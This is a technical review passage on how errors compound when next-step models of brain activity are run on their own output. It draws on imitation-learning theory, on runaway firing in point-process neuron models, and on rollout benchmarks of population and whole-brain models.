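ε is now measured on the states the policy itself reaches, and the expert's demonstrations may not include them. Ross and colleagues solved this with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). A first policy trains on a record of the expert performing the task. That policy then performs the task, and the program saves every state the policy reaches, including the bad ones. The expert gives the right action for each saved state. The program adds these answers to the dataset, a new policy trains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats.

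After a number of rounds roughly proportional to u · T, at least one of the policies has an excess cost of at most u · T · ε plus a constant, where ε is now the error of the best single policy on all the states collected. The excess cost again grows linearly with T because the policy trains on the kinds of states it will meet in use. The expert's answers also show it how to recover from errors. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.*, where it did better than earlier methods.

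Rajaraman and colleagues constructed problems in which a policy that reaches an unfamiliar state cannot get back. They proved that no algorithm avoids quadratic growth in error for these problems, even if it can query the expert throughout training.

### When the length of the run stops mattering

The quadratic bound counts mistakes without asking how the policy trained. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied training with log loss. The Poisson loss for spike counts is an example, so ordinary next-step training on spikes uses the right objective. For a deterministic expert, they proved that with probability 1 − δ the excess cost is at most

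8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest possible total cost of a run, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of independent demonstrations. The length of the run does not appear.

The proof uses the probability that the policy and the expert disagree at least once during a run. Their runs are identical until the first disagreement, so this probability is the same whether it is measured on the states the expert reaches or those the policy reaches. A policy that does well on the expert's states therefore also does well on its own. Minimizing log loss controls this probability because, by the chain rule, it fits the distribution of whole runs. Consistent with this, policies for a simulated walking figure and for the Atari game *BeamRider* did no worse on longer runs when the total reward stayed on the same scale. In a task of closing brackets in the right order, error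 did grow with length, which the researchers attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex expert.

The result rests on several assumptions, and a next-step model of a brain meets only some of them.

The policy must use the same parameters at every step, or at least share them across steps, as neural models do. The total cost R must also stay fixed as the run gets longer. This holds if the whole rollout gets a single score between 0 and 1, for example for whether the simulated person makes the right choice at the end. If each bin can add up to 1 to the total, then R = T and the excess grows linearly with T.

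The error shrinks as 1/n only if the expert is deterministic, and as far as the recorded neurons show, the brain is not. For a random expert the error shrinks as 1/√n, and if every step is scored, the number of demonstrations required grows as T².

The demonstrations must be independent and as long as the run. This condition matters more for brains than for robots, because a robot can repeat a task many times. For example, a session of 144,000 bins yields 144 demonstrations for rollouts of 1,000 bins (50 seconds), but only 2 for hour-long rollouts. With a fixed amount of recording M and rollouts of length T, the number of demonstrations is M/T, so a bound proportional to 1/n becomes proportional to T/M and again grows with the length of the run. Pieces of one session also aren't independent, since they share the same mood, arousal and electrode positions.

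Finally, the candidate policies must include the expert. Partial recordings violate this assumption more plainly than the others, and Foster and colleagues mostly leave open what happens when it fails.

Rohatgi and colleagues study that case. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole sequences and the true one, which is zero when the two are the same. They construct problems in which the best available model is within ε² of the truth, but next-step training with log loss leads to a different model, whose distance is at least of order ε² · T until it reaches its ceiling. The error comes from the training objective, since a good model is available. With ε² = 0.0001 and constants ignored, the error saturates after about 10,000 steps, again about 8 minutes of simulated activity.

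Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no objective that adds up a loss for each step can remove this factor of T in general. An estimator that compares whole sequences avoids it but is computationally impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the factor of T over all problems of this type. When each step has only two possible outputs, though, extra computation can shrink it by any chosen constant factor.

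*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tests policies that imitate an expert who can see more than they can, much as a brain has access to all its neurons and a model only to the recorded ones. Behavior cloning got much worse on longer runs, while DAgger declined less. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence on length in similar tasks where the policy could represent the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* concludes that misspecification may be a more fundamental reason that error grows with length than a shortage of data. If the same holds for neural models, recording more neurons will improve long rollouts more than recording the same neurons for longer.

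### Spikes and fluorescence

Spike counts are whole numbers, like the discrete moves in a game, while fluorescence can take any value in a range, like the force on a robot's joint. According to *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025), going from discrete to continuous actions can change the growth of error from polynomial to exponential.

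Their setting looks harmless. The expert is deterministic and smooth, meaning that a small change of state changes its action only slightly. The system is stable, so the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody controls it and when the expert does. The policy must learn from demonstrations alone, without knowing how the system responds to its actions. They call a policy simple if it is smooth, looks only at the current state and adds the same random noise everywhere. For some problems that fit this description, every simple policy has an error in use of at least the order of

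1.05^T · ε

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. Here ε is the error that a good algorithm can reach on the expert's own states. If ε = 0.0001, and leaving aside the constants and the ceiling, the error reaches 1 after 189 steps, or about 9 seconds in 50-millisecond bins.

The proof uses two systems whose demonstrations look identical. In each system, the expert's reactions make deviations shrink, but the same reactions would destabilize the other system. The demonstrations never include a deviation in the direction that would distinguish the systems, so any simple policy that copies the expert along the demonstrated directions amplifies deviations in at least one of them. Doing nothing would be safe in both, since each system is stable by itself, but it would not imitate the expert.

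In simulations of such a system, the learned policies' error when controlling the system rose during training, while their error on held-out expert data fell. Random actions did better than every learned policy. If the system can be unstable without the expert's control, error can grow as fast as 2^T over T steps, whichever policy is used. At that rate, an error of 0.0001 exceeds 1 after 14 steps, or 0.7 seconds.

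Foster's result does not rule out compounding error here because it requires a policy that usually matches the expert's action exactly. A policy for real-valued actions can come within 1/n of the right value everywhere and still almost never match it exactly.

Simchowitz and colleagues also found that policies can avoid the exponential growth of error in their example by making their randomness depend on the state or by outputting several actions at a time, which is called action chunking. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes the benefit of chunking to predicting actions from past states. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary behavior cloning has only limited compounding error when the demonstrations are spread over the area around the expert's path.

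A calcium model that trains on squared or absolute error and feeds its prediction straight back into its window is a smooth deterministic policy, so it belongs to the class for which the theorem shows that error can grow exponentially. Adding the same Gaussian noise at every step does not change this. However, the theorem concerns a deterministic expert, and neural signals are noisy. A model that outputs a full probability distribution can closely match the distribution of a noisy signal without ever predicting a value exactly, so the exponential result may not apply to it. Neural recordings also have some of the spread that helps behavior cloning, but only in directions where the brain's own noise moves its activity.

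Compounding error can remain a problem after a continuous signal is converted into discrete levels. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) finds that the resulting rounding error grows only polynomially with the length of the run if the system is stable and the policy gives similar distributions of actions in similar states. Dividing the range into simple bins tends to preserve this similarity. Learned codes can lose it even when their rounding error on the recorded data is small, which leads to large errors in use.

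Spike counts need no such rounding, but binning discards the timing of spikes within a bin, which adds to the misspecification if later activity depends on that timing. A modeler can also lose the advantage of discrete data by accident. If the model predicts 0.2 spikes and the rollout feeds back 0.2 instead of drawing a 0 or a 1, the simulation becomes continuous and runs on fractional counts that never occurred in the recordings.

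### A transition rule that the modeler knows

Imitation is provably easier when the transition, the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, is known. The designer of a driving robot does not know exactly what will happen on the road when the wheel turns. In a simulated brain without a body or a world, the transition is known because it is a line of code that appends the new activity pattern to the model's input and drops the oldest one.

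*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) compares imitation with known and unknown transitions, for a deterministic expert and a finite number of states S. With N demonstrations of T steps each and unknown transitions, the best possible worst-case error is of order S · T²/N. With known transitions, an algorithm called MIMIC-MD reduces it to order S · T^1.5/N, which is about 32 times smaller at T = 1,000. The paper also proves that no algorithm can lower the exponent below 1.5. MIMIC-MD copies the expert in states that appear in the demonstrations. In other states, it picks actions that bring the overall distribution of visited states close to the expert's, which requires knowing where each action leads.

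The numbers do not carry over to brains, because S would be the number of possible activity patterns, which is astronomically large. The idea of recovery carries over only in part. If the state is the whole history, as it is for Rohatgi's language model, a wrong pattern stays in it and no later action can lead back to a state the expert visited. With a sliding window of 10 bins, the wrong pattern drops out after half a second, and the rollout can return to states like those in the training data if the patterns in between are good enough.

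Known transitions also weaken the exponential result. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that their proof depends on uncertainty about the system. A modeler who knew the system, and knew that the expert keeps it stable, would only need to search among policies that also keep it stable, though the search might be slow. In a neural rollout, the loop consists only of the model and the append rule, so a modeler can calculate whether deviations grow, shrink or persist.

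But this moves the uncertainty from the environment to the expert. The modeler can check that a model is stable, but not whether the brain would have responded to a deviation as the model does. The two models of a circular orbit, one that shrinks deviations and one that lets them grow, both use the append rule correctly and differ only in what they assume about the brain. Choosing the stable one is reasonable if the brain is stable too. If the brain is chaotic, the assumption that the expert keeps the system stable is false and no longer offers any reassurance.

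The advantage shrinks once the simulation gets a body, as in the embodied digital twins that Mineault and colleagues propose. A programmer knows the rules of a virtual world, but the brain activity was recorded from a person living in the real world. The simulated brain is then affected by both its own errors and an environment that responds differently from the one in its training data.

### States the brain never entered

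Spencer and colleagues sort imitation problems by difficulty. In the easy regime, the policy can represent the expert exactly, and collecting more data is enough. In the hard regime, it can't, and its mistakes lead to states the expert never visits, so error of order T²ε is unavoidable unless the expert can answer questions. In the regime between them, which they call Goldilocks, the policy is still imperfect, but the expert visits every state the policy reaches, and the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Ordinary behavior cloning then has an excess cost of at most C · u · T · ε, or T²ε if that is smaller.

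ALICE is a family of algorithms proposed for the Goldilocks regime. It uses a simulator to find which states the policy tends to reach, then gives more weight in training to the expert's recorded actions in those states. This brings the error back to linear growth without querying the expert again. A neural model without a body needs no separate simulator, because running it on its own output shows which states it reaches. ALICE only reweights existing recordings, so it can't add information about states that are missing from them.

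Brain recordings are partial, which rules out the easy regime. The same model may be in the Goldilocks regime for deviations that the brain's own noise produces and in the hard regime for deviations it never produces. In the hard regime, the ratio C is infinite, so reweighting does not help.

In the hard regime, the theoretical remedy is DAgger, which needs an expert who can say what to do in hypothetical situations. A driver can look at a picture of a car halfway into a ditch and say which way to turn. Researchers can't find out what a brain would do after a pattern of activity it has never produced, because they can't put it into an arbitrary state, although stimulation can push small groups of neurons. The recorded activity also doesn't fully determine what comes next, because that also depends on unrecorded neurons and synapses.

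More passive recording doesn't fill this gap. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study policies trained in one environment and used in another, where the expert would visit different states. They note that even infinite demonstrations from the training environment cannot determine what the expert does in states it never visits there. Their policy runs alongside a small set of alternatives that fit the demonstrations equally well, and it stops the first time one of them would act differently.

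For neural rollouts, this would mean running several equally good next-step models and stopping when their predictions diverge. That would at least detect when the recordings no longer determine what happens next. Goel and colleagues' guarantee does not transfer, however, because their algorithm also needs records of the states that the expert visits in the new environment, and no such records exist for a simulated brain that has drifted away from its recordings.

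### Copying a person instead of earning a reward

All of these bounds compare total costs or rewards. By that measure, a cloned driver who takes a slightly different line through a bend does no worse, and two policies that win the same game are equally good. There is no comparable score for how faithfully a model reproduces a particular person.

Some of the theory suits this aim because it controls the whole distribution of runs. Rohatgi and colleagues note that if the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution and the true one is D, then the model's average on any score between 0 and 1 is at most D below the true average. The score doesn't have to be known in advance, and could be whether the simulated person keeps a promise an hour into the run. A small enough D over whole rollouts would therefore guarantee that the model's average is close to the true average on every such score,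 including those nobody thought to test.

The guarantee is weak for rare choices. If D is 0.01, an act that the real person performs in one run out of a thousand could be missing from the simulation, or occur about ten times as often, without violating the bound. Rare acts such as risking one's life for a stranger or betraying a friend can matter a great deal to what a person's values are.

The meaning of u also changes. A driver recovers by getting back into the lane, but a simulated person's return to normal brain activity might not undo a mistake. If an error during a rollout creates a false memory of an insult, neural activity could look typical again a second later, while the person's attitude to someone stays altered for the rest of the run. When error is measured by firing rates, u is small and errors add up slowly, but when it is measured by fidelity to the person, u can be as large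 as the time that remains, which makes the bound u · T · ε quadratic in T again.

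## Single-neuron models that fire without limit

Some of the simplest next-step models in neuroscience provide the best measurements of how long a rollout lasts before it fails. Each uses the times of a single neuron's past spikes to predict when that neuron will fire. In a rollout, many of these models end in runaway excitation, firing hundreds of times a second without pause.

### How a model neuron excites itself

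The models are point-process models, which treat spikes as events in continuous time and give the neuron a firing rate at every moment:

λ(t) = c · exp( η(t − t₁) + η(t − t₂) + … )

Here c is the baseline rate, and t₁, t₂ and so on are the times of past spikes. The history filter η is a function of the time since a spike. Each past spike multiplies the rate by e^η, lowering it where η is negative and raising it where η is positive. Modelers fit c and η by maximum likelihood with teacher forcing.

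Gerhard, Deger and Truccolo (2017), in *On the stability and dynamics of stochastic spiking neuron models*, simulated a neuron with a baseline of 5 spikes per second. Each spike initially multiplied the rate by about 2.7, and the logarithm of this factor decayed with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. One spike raises the rate to about 14 per second, which adds only 0.13 spikes on average before the effect fades. But three spikes in quick succession raise the rate to about 100 per second, and six would raise it to about 2,000, so a chance burst can keep itself going. The simulated neuron fired irregularly for a while and then switched to nonstop firing. The switch came almost at once when each spike multiplied the rate by 20, and never happened when each spike lowered the rate.

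Forbidding excitatory filters would exclude models of some real neurons. *Capturing the dynamical repertoire of single neurons with generalized linear models* (2016) fits the same kind of model to a simulated neuron that can either stay silent or fire steadily. The fitted filter has a positive part about 10 milliseconds after each spike, and this self-excitation sustains the steady firing.

### Where the firing rate settles

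To predict a model's long-run behavior, Gerhard and colleagues calculated a curve f(A), which gives the firing rate the model produces next if the neuron has been firing at an average rate A. A rate that reproduces itself, so that f(A) = A, is called a fixed point.

Their calculation treats the latest spike separately and averages over the earlier ones. Todorov and Truccolo (2019), in *Stability of stochastic finite-size spiking-neuron networks*, compare it with several alternatives, including a simpler formula that averages over all past spikes:

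f(A) = c · exp(A · Γ), where Γ = ∫ (e^η(s) − 1) ds

For the example neuron, Γ is about 0.026 seconds, which gives fixed points at 5.8 and 121 spikes per second. If the neuron has been firing at 100, the formula gives 70, then 31, and the rate falls back to 5.8. If it has been firing at 130, the formula gives 154, then 290, and the rate keeps climbing. So 5.8 is stable and 121 is a tipping point. The slope of f, which acts as the multiplier L, is about 0.15 at the lower rate and 3.2 at the tipping point, so the model damps small disturbances and amplifies large ones.

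The firing rate cannot climb indefinitely, because a neuron cannot fire again for a short time after each spike. Gerhard and colleagues set this refractory period to 2 milliseconds, which limits the rate to 500 spikes per second and creates another stable fixed point close to that limit. They considered any rate above 450 spikes per second unrealistic and classified models by the firing rates at their stable fixed points.

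They then fitted models to 99 neurons from movement-related areas of monkey cortex, using one second from each trial in which the monkey was preparing to move. They simulated each model 48 times for 1,000 seconds.

| Class | Stable firing rates | Neurons | Result of the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | only realistic ones | 11 | no run escaped |
| Fragile | a realistic one and one near the limit | 86 | no run escaped for 53 models; the other 33 had average escape times of 4 to 45,000 seconds |
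| Divergent | only near the limit | 2 | average escape times of 2 and 86 seconds |

The escape time is how long a run keeps firing at a realistic rate. Of the 99 models, 35 had a finite escape time. The longest estimate, 12.5 hours, is far longer than any single run because Gerhard and colleagues assumed that a model is equally likely to escape at any moment. They divided the total time that a model's 48 runs spent before escaping by the number of runs that escaped. One escape among 48 runs gives an estimate of about 47,000 seconds (13 hours), so the longest estimate rests on roughly one escape.

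Under the same assumption, a model with an average escape time of 45,000 seconds has an 8% chance of escaping within an hour and an 85% chance of escaping within a day. For the 53 fragile models that never escaped, 48,000 seconds of simulation rules out, with 95% confidence, only average escape times below about 4.5 hours.

Whether a fragile model is usable therefore depends on the length of the run. Gerhard and colleagues suggest treating a model as stable if its expected escape time is much longer than the planned simulation. This criterion is reasonable for a simulated experiment of a few seconds, but it would exclude most of these models from a simulation lasting days.

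### Passing the standard tests

The usual check on such a model is the time-rescaling test. The researcher adds up the model's predicted rate over each interval between successive spikes. If the model is right, these totals follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and a standard statistical test compares them with that distribution.

This test did not distinguish models that worked in simulation from those that ran away. A model of a neuron in the cortex of a person with epilepsy passed, but some of its simulated runs diverged almost immediately. A model of a neuron in a monkey's premotor cortex passed on both training and held-out data, but its simulated firing ran away after about 10 seconds. A model of a rhythmically bursting crab neuron also passed, and its simulations reproduced the bursts.

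Like the other usual measures of fit, the test predicts only from the recorded past, so it never checks how the model responds to the dense bursts that a simulation can produce. The recordings also contain little evidence about dense firing. The premotor neuron fired about 24 times a second, so its 400-millisecond filter covered around 10 spikes. At 450 spikes per second, it would cover 180. The formula would then multiply 180 separate effects together, although the data constrained the result only for about 10.

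In *Multistep Inference for Generalized Linear Spiking Models Curbs Runaway Excitation*, Hocker and Park (2017) attribute the instability to the one-step training objective and report that a likelihood covering several future steps can remove it.

### Why a cap on the rate does not help

The refractory period already limits firing to 500 spikes per second, which Todorov and Truccolo point out makes every one of these models stable in the strict mathematical sense. But this cap doesn't change the tipping point, and a model that runs away still fires at nearly the maximum rate, at almost perfectly regular intervals.

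A much lower cap, such as 100 spikes per second, could work for the example neuron because it would keep the rate below the tipping point at 121. However, real neurons fire in short bursts far above their average rate. Chen, Xin and colleagues, in *Stability of Point Process Spiking Neuron Models*, analyzed recordings from goldfish retinal cells that averaged 32 spikes per second but fired about every 7 milliseconds within a burst, or roughly 140 times a second. A model capped at 100 could not reproduce those bursts.

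Gerhard and colleagues tried two other simple repairs. They replaced the exponential with functions that grow linearly at high rates, but the same models still diverged. Firing can still grow without limit under a linear function if each spike triggers more than one further spike on average. They also tried letting only the latest spike affect the rate. This kept the rates finite, but the average rate no longer matched the recording, and the correlations between successive intervals disappeared.

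Constraining the fit worked better. They repeated the maximum likelihood search for the premotor neuron, rejecting every set of parameters that was fragile or divergent under their theory. The resulting model fired at about the recorded rate and reproduced the correlations between intervals. On held-out data, its advantage over a constant-rate model was 2.43 bits per second, about 16% less than the unconstrained fit's 2.90. The two fits predicted spikes in 1-millisecond bins about equally well. This was a proof of concept on one neuron.

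### Bad data or a bad model

Chen and colleagues reanalyzed two of these unstable cases and traced both to features of the data that the model left out. The premotor neuron's firing rose during the one-second recording, but the model had a constant baseline and could account for the rise only through self-excitation. When they let the baseline change over time, the fit improved slightly and the simulations stayed stable.

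In the human recording, two of the ten trials had unusually many spikes. Removing both made the model stable, but removing only one of them or any other pair did not. The datasets were also small, with roughly 240 spikes for the monkey neuron and 100 for the human one, estimated by multiplying firing rate by recording time. With so few spikes, the fitted parameters can fall in the unstable range by chance.

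These findings weaken the case that runaway firing is inherent in next-step models, but the repairs suit a short experiment better than a long rollout. A time-varying baseline describes only the recorded second. Chen and colleagues simulated beyond it by holding the baseline at its final value, but a longer simulation would need a rule for how the baseline changes. Removing unusual trials makes sense if the recording equipment failed, but if the neuron does sometimes fire much more than usual, a faithful model has to produce those episodes and then return to normal.

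They also tested models in which only a fixed number of the latest spikes affect the firing rate, each through its own filter. The rate is then a product of a few factors, so it has a limit set by the fit. None of these models was unstable. The separate filters matter, because the model of the human neuron still ran away when the last five spikes shared one filter. They concluded that no universal rule guarantees stability and that each dataset needs its own checks.

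The constant-baseline models also leave out inhibition that limits firing in real neurons. Gerhard and colleagues note that experiments have found long-lasting inhibition from past spikes under some conditions, and that adding it to the filter would probably prevent runaway firing. Inhibition from neighboring cells also limits firing in a living cortex, but a model of one neuron doesn't include it.

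### Training on simulated spike trains

Another approach is to include the simulations in the training objective. Arribas and colleagues fitted a point-process model to a neuron in a monkey's parietal cortex during a decision task, using 50 trials for training and 50 for validation. They then simulated 8,000 trials and counted a trial as runaway if its average firing rate was more than three times the highest rate in any recorded trial. With the ordinary maximum likelihood fit, 4.4% of the simulated trials ran away. If that risk stayed constant, a rollout as long as 16 trials would run away about half the time.

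Their alternative objective adds a penalty for the mismatch between recorded and simulated spike trains:

loss = −log likelihood + α · MMD²

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Here x and x′ are recorded spike trains, y and y′ are simulated ones, and k scores how similar two trains are, for example in their autocorrelation (how strongly firing at one moment predicts firing a little later). If simulated trains resemble recorded ones as closely as the trains in each group resemble one another, the three terms cancel. The weight α sets how much the mismatch counts. Each training step simulates 100 new trials, measures the mismatch and adjusts the parameters. The likelihood term is still needed because, with some similarity scores, a model that ignores its own past can reduce the mismatch to zero.

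Arribas and colleagues tried five versions of the penalty. In the least stable version, a median of 0.1% of simulated trials ran away, and in the most stable, none did. All five fitted the training trials less well than maximum likelihood did, but one achieved a higher likelihood on the validation trials, so part of maximum likelihood's advantage in training was overfitting. Raising α made runaway trials rarer but worsened the match on other statistics. Even a failure rate of 0.1% noticeably distorted the average autocorrelation, because a runaway trial contains so many spikes.

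They also compared the mismatch penalty with a standard method that shrinks all of the filter's coefficients toward zero, using the monkey premotor and human recordings that had produced unstable fits. Both methods kept the firing rates stable, but the mismatch penalty reduced the likelihood less because it mainly weakened the delayed part of the self-excitation and left more of the filter intact.

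The penalty can correct only failures that happen in the simulated trials. If one trial in 1,000 runs away, a training step with 100 trials has about a 10% chance of including one. A failure that typically takes hours to develop would almost never appear in short trials. Having no runaways in 8,000 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 2,700. Longer simulations would catch more failures, but simulating and comparing spike trains is already the most computationally demanding part of the method.

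### Networks and the large models of 2025 and 2026

In a network, neurons can excite one another as well as themselves. Todorov and Truccolo fitted models to 100 groups of 100 neurons from a simulated patch of cortex with 78,000 neurons. None of the models fired without limit at first. After the researchers deliberately raised the input to one layer by a factor of 1.7 and refitted the models, 17 of the 100 did. The method used to classify single neurons, extended to networks, identified all 17 but also wrongly flagged 87% of the models that stayed stable. A modified version still identified all 17 and wrongly flagged 19% of the stable models.

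According to *A new inference approach for training shallow and deep generalized linear models* (Mahuas, Isacchini and colleagues, 2020), connection strengths fitted under one kind of stimulus often fail to carry over to another, and the network's activity can then grow without limit.

No one appears to have published a test that classifies the large neural models of 2025 and 2026 as stable, fragile or divergent, or that measures their escape times. The closest is by Minnick and colleagues, who ran rollouts of at most 20 steps, or one second, which is shorter than the fastest escape in the monkey data. They scored the rollouts by correlation with the recording, which can fall even when firing rates remain realistic. *Energy-based Autoregressive Generation for Neural Population Dynamics* (2025) compares statistics of generated and recorded spike trains, such as the distribution of total spike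 counts. This would reveal runaway firing within the generated samples, but not how long a model would remain stable in a longer run.

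## What population and whole-brain models do in rollouts

Tests of models that predict hundreds or thousands of neurons together are much shorter than the 1,000-second runs of the single-neuron models. The tests described here cover one to 40 seconds, and some don't feed the model's output back in as input.

### Direct and recursive forecasts

In a rollout, the model forecasts recursively, continuing from its own predictions. A direct model computes each future step from the recorded past alone, so its forecasts are not rollouts and their errors cannot compound. Direct forecasts still get worse with distance, because the recorded past holds less information about the far future.

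Among the direct zebrafish models of Lueckmann and colleagues, the most accurate one for short contexts works on the microscope video instead of on each neuron's brightness over time. It takes the lead time as an extra input, so for a lead time of 20 it outputs frame 20 without computing the 19 frames before it. Its advantage was largest one frame ahead. At 32 frames (about half a minute) ahead, with four frames of context, fewer than half of the test runs (53 of 120, across models and stimuli) beat a forecast that ignores current brain activity and repeats each neuron's average response to earlier showings of the same stimulus. With 256 frames of context, the models clearly beat this forecast. A decent score at 32 frames can therefore come from the repetition of the stimuli, and it doesn't show how the same model would behave when run on its own output.

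*POCO* (Duan, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared direct and recursive models on calcium recordings from zebrafish, mice and the worm *C. elegans*. *Benchmarking Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting Models on Neural Activity* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025) made the same comparison for the mouse cortex, using models that also output how uncertain each forecast is.

The other three groups ran their main models recursively. Minnick and colleagues rolled out seven networks on mouse spikes. Fatehmanesh Vegas, Gornet and colleagues (2025), in *A Sensing Whole Brain Zebrafish Foundation Model for Neuron Dynamics and Behavior*, predicted each neuron's probability of firing, which they had estimated from calcium signals. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *BrainVista*, predicted the fMRI signals of people watching videos. The zebrafish and fMRI models receive the true stimulus at every step of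 the rollout, so brain activity is the only part of their input that comes from their own output.

| Study | Data | Time step | Context | Furthest forecast | Type | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnick and colleagues | mouse spikes, one session for the rollouts | 50 ms | 10 steps (0.5 s) | 20 steps (1 s) | recursive | correlation |
| Lu and colleagues | calcium signal of four mouse cortical regions | 29 ms | differs by model | 70 steps (2 s) | both | error of the predicted range |
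| Duan and colleagues | calcium, five datasets from three species | 0.2 to 0.9 s | 48 steps (9 to 44 s) | 16 steps (3 to 15 s) | both | squared error relative to copying the last frame |
| Lueckmann and colleagues | calcium, 71,721 zebrafish neurons | 0.9 s | 4 or 256 steps (4 s or 4 min) | 32 steps (29 s) | direct | absolute error |
| Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues | firing probabilities, whole zebrafish brain | about 0.3 s | 12 steps (4 s) | no length given in the text | recursive, true stimulus | absolute error |
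| Yin and colleagues | fMRI from 40 people in three datasets | 0.8, 1.5 or 2 s | 40 steps (32 to 80 s) | 20 steps (16, 30 or 40 s) | recursive, true stimulus | correlation across brain regions |

### How quickly accuracy falls

In Minnick and colleagues' one-step predictions, the correlation between predicted and real spike counts of individual neurons averages between 0.08 and 0.17 across the 39 sessions, depending on the network. They ran their rollouts on one representative session, where the five best networks had lost nearly all of this correlation by about step 10, or half a second. The correlation for the activity pattern of the whole population lasted longer in most networks, but in two of the recurrent networks it was unstable after step 5 and at times negative.

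Half a second is also when the last recorded bin drops out of the model's window. Over those ten steps, the model's own predictions replace the recorded bins, and the remaining recorded bins get older, which would lower even a perfect model's accuracy. The rollout scores mix the two effects. Separating them would require training the same networks to predict two, five or ten bins ahead directly from the same half second of recording, and comparing those forecasts with the rollouts. The benchmark trains its models only on one-step prediction.

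The exception was a network whose units emit spikes. Its correlation for individual neurons was still about 0.07 at step 20. The researchers suggest that such a network cannot amplify small continuous errors as easily as networks that output firing rates. That may be right, but this network also had the lowest one-step correlation of the seven, averaging 0.08, so its correlation could not drop much.

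Yin and colleagues' fMRI rollouts kept some accuracy for longer. They measured accuracy by pattern correlation, the correlation between predicted and recorded activity across brain regions at one moment. They tested their model on three datasets and, for reference, scored TRIBE, which predicts fMRI responses from video, sound and text and receives no brain activity.

| Dataset | Rollout length | Their model | TRIBE (stimulus only) |
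|---|---|---|---|
| Algonauts 2025 (4 people, 1.5-second steps) | 1 step | 0.560 | 0.355 |
| | 10 steps | 0.310 | 0.196 |
| | 20 steps | 0.209 | 0.132 |
| CineBrain (6 people, 0.8-second steps) | 1 step | 0.910 | 0.486 |
| | 10 steps | 0.680 | 0.363 |
| | 20 steps | 0.564 | 0.301 |
| HAD (30 people, 2-second steps) | 1 step | 0.621 | 0.542 |
| | 10 steps | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| | 20 steps | 0.295 | 0.185 |

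Each score is defined as an average over all steps of the rollout, so performance on the last steps is worse than the score suggests. On the HAD dataset, the average is 0.339 over 10 steps and 0.295 over 20, which implies an average of about 0.25 over steps 11 to 20.

Yin and colleagues attribute the decline in the recursive models to error that accumulates during the rollout. TRIBE's scores make this harder to accept as the whole explanation. TRIBE has no feedback loop and maps a film onto brain activity, so it should do about as well 20 steps into a forecast as at the first step. Yet between 1 and 20 steps its score fell by 63% on the first dataset and 38% on the second, exactly as much as the recursive model's, and it fell by more than the recursive model's on the third. Part of the decline may therefore come from how the researchers scored long forecasts or adapted TRIBE to them, and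 the scores do not show how much compounding error contributed.

One experiment by Yin and colleagues comes closer to isolating compounding error. In an ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind large language models, the model's internal representation of the film can draw on earlier brain activity. During a rollout that activity is the model's own output, so its errors can leak into the representation of the film, which would otherwise be error-free. Yin and colleagues blocked this path and compared the two versions on the Algonauts data. The blocked version was ahead by only 0.008 after one step, by 0.040 after 10 and by 0.067 after 20. Compounding error would make the advantage grow with rollout length in this way. Yin and colleagues say the result fits this explanation but does not prove it.

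### Why the POCO comparison does not isolate compounding error

The worst result for a recursive model comes from Duan and colleagues. They measure forecasts against the simplest possible rival, which copies the last recorded frame 16 times:

score = 1 − (model's squared error) / (squared error of copying)

A score of 0 means the model does no better than copying, and −1 means its error is twice as large. Calcium signals change slowly, so copying is hard to beat over a few frames. The group trained a plain recursive Transformer separately on each session. It scored −0.88 and −0.05 on two zebrafish datasets and −0.32 and −1.02 on two worm datasets, and beat copying only on mice (0.31). The group's own model, POCO, predicts all 16 frames directly and scored between 0.08 and 0.47 under the same conditions.

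Several other results in the study are evidence against feedback being the cause of the Transformer's poor scores. TSMixer, a direct model, also scored worse than copying on two datasets, at −0.55 and −0.20. The half of POCO that summarizes the whole population, tested alone and predicting the 16 frames directly, scored −0.97 on the first zebrafish dataset. The recursive Transformer scored −0.78 there when both models were trained on all sessions together. Two other recursive models scored better than copying on all five datasets. On simulated data from a chaotic network of 300 neurons, the recursive Transformer did better than POCO.

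The failing models may have in common the way they represent the brain. The Transformer compresses each frame of population activity into 512 numbers and reconstructs every neuron from them. POCO starts from each neuron's own recent trace and uses the population only to adjust the forecast. For a slow signal, the neuron's own last value is the best single predictor, and that value is hard to recover once a model has mixed all the neurons together. The worm recordings also have only about 1,600 to 3,100 frames per session, which is little data for a Transformer.

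The recursive models differ in training as well as design. One received the true state every fourth step during the first part of each training sequence, then ran only on its own output for the last 16 steps. A controlled test of compounding error would use the same network, data and context, and change only whether the model predicts step 16 directly or through its own 15 earlier predictions.

### Error that levels off

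Fatehmanesh Vegas and colleagues report that error in their zebrafish rollouts grows sublinearly, with each step adding less error than the one before. They describe the rollouts as stable and report that simulated activity neither dies out nor becomes excessive. The model had not trained on the fish it was tested on, which makes the result more impressive than one from a later part of a recording it had trained on.

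Sublinear error growth has several possible causes, though. The model may contract toward the right activity, or its random errors may partly cancel. Errors also level off once the rollout has lost all connection to the recording, because the difference between two bounded signals is itself bounded. For example, a firing probability lies between 0 and 1, so its absolute error can never exceed 1.

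The level at which the error flattens can tell these cases apart. Once a rollout no longer tracks the recording, their correlation is zero, and the squared error becomes

error = V(model) + V(brain) + (difference between their averages)²

where V is the variance of activity over time. With V(brain) set to 1, a flat line at the average again has an error of 1, and healthy but unrelated activity has an error of 2. A rollout whose fluctuations are half as large as the brain's falls in between, with a variance of 0.25 and an error of 1.25. A model that still tracks the recording can have any error, including one well below 1.

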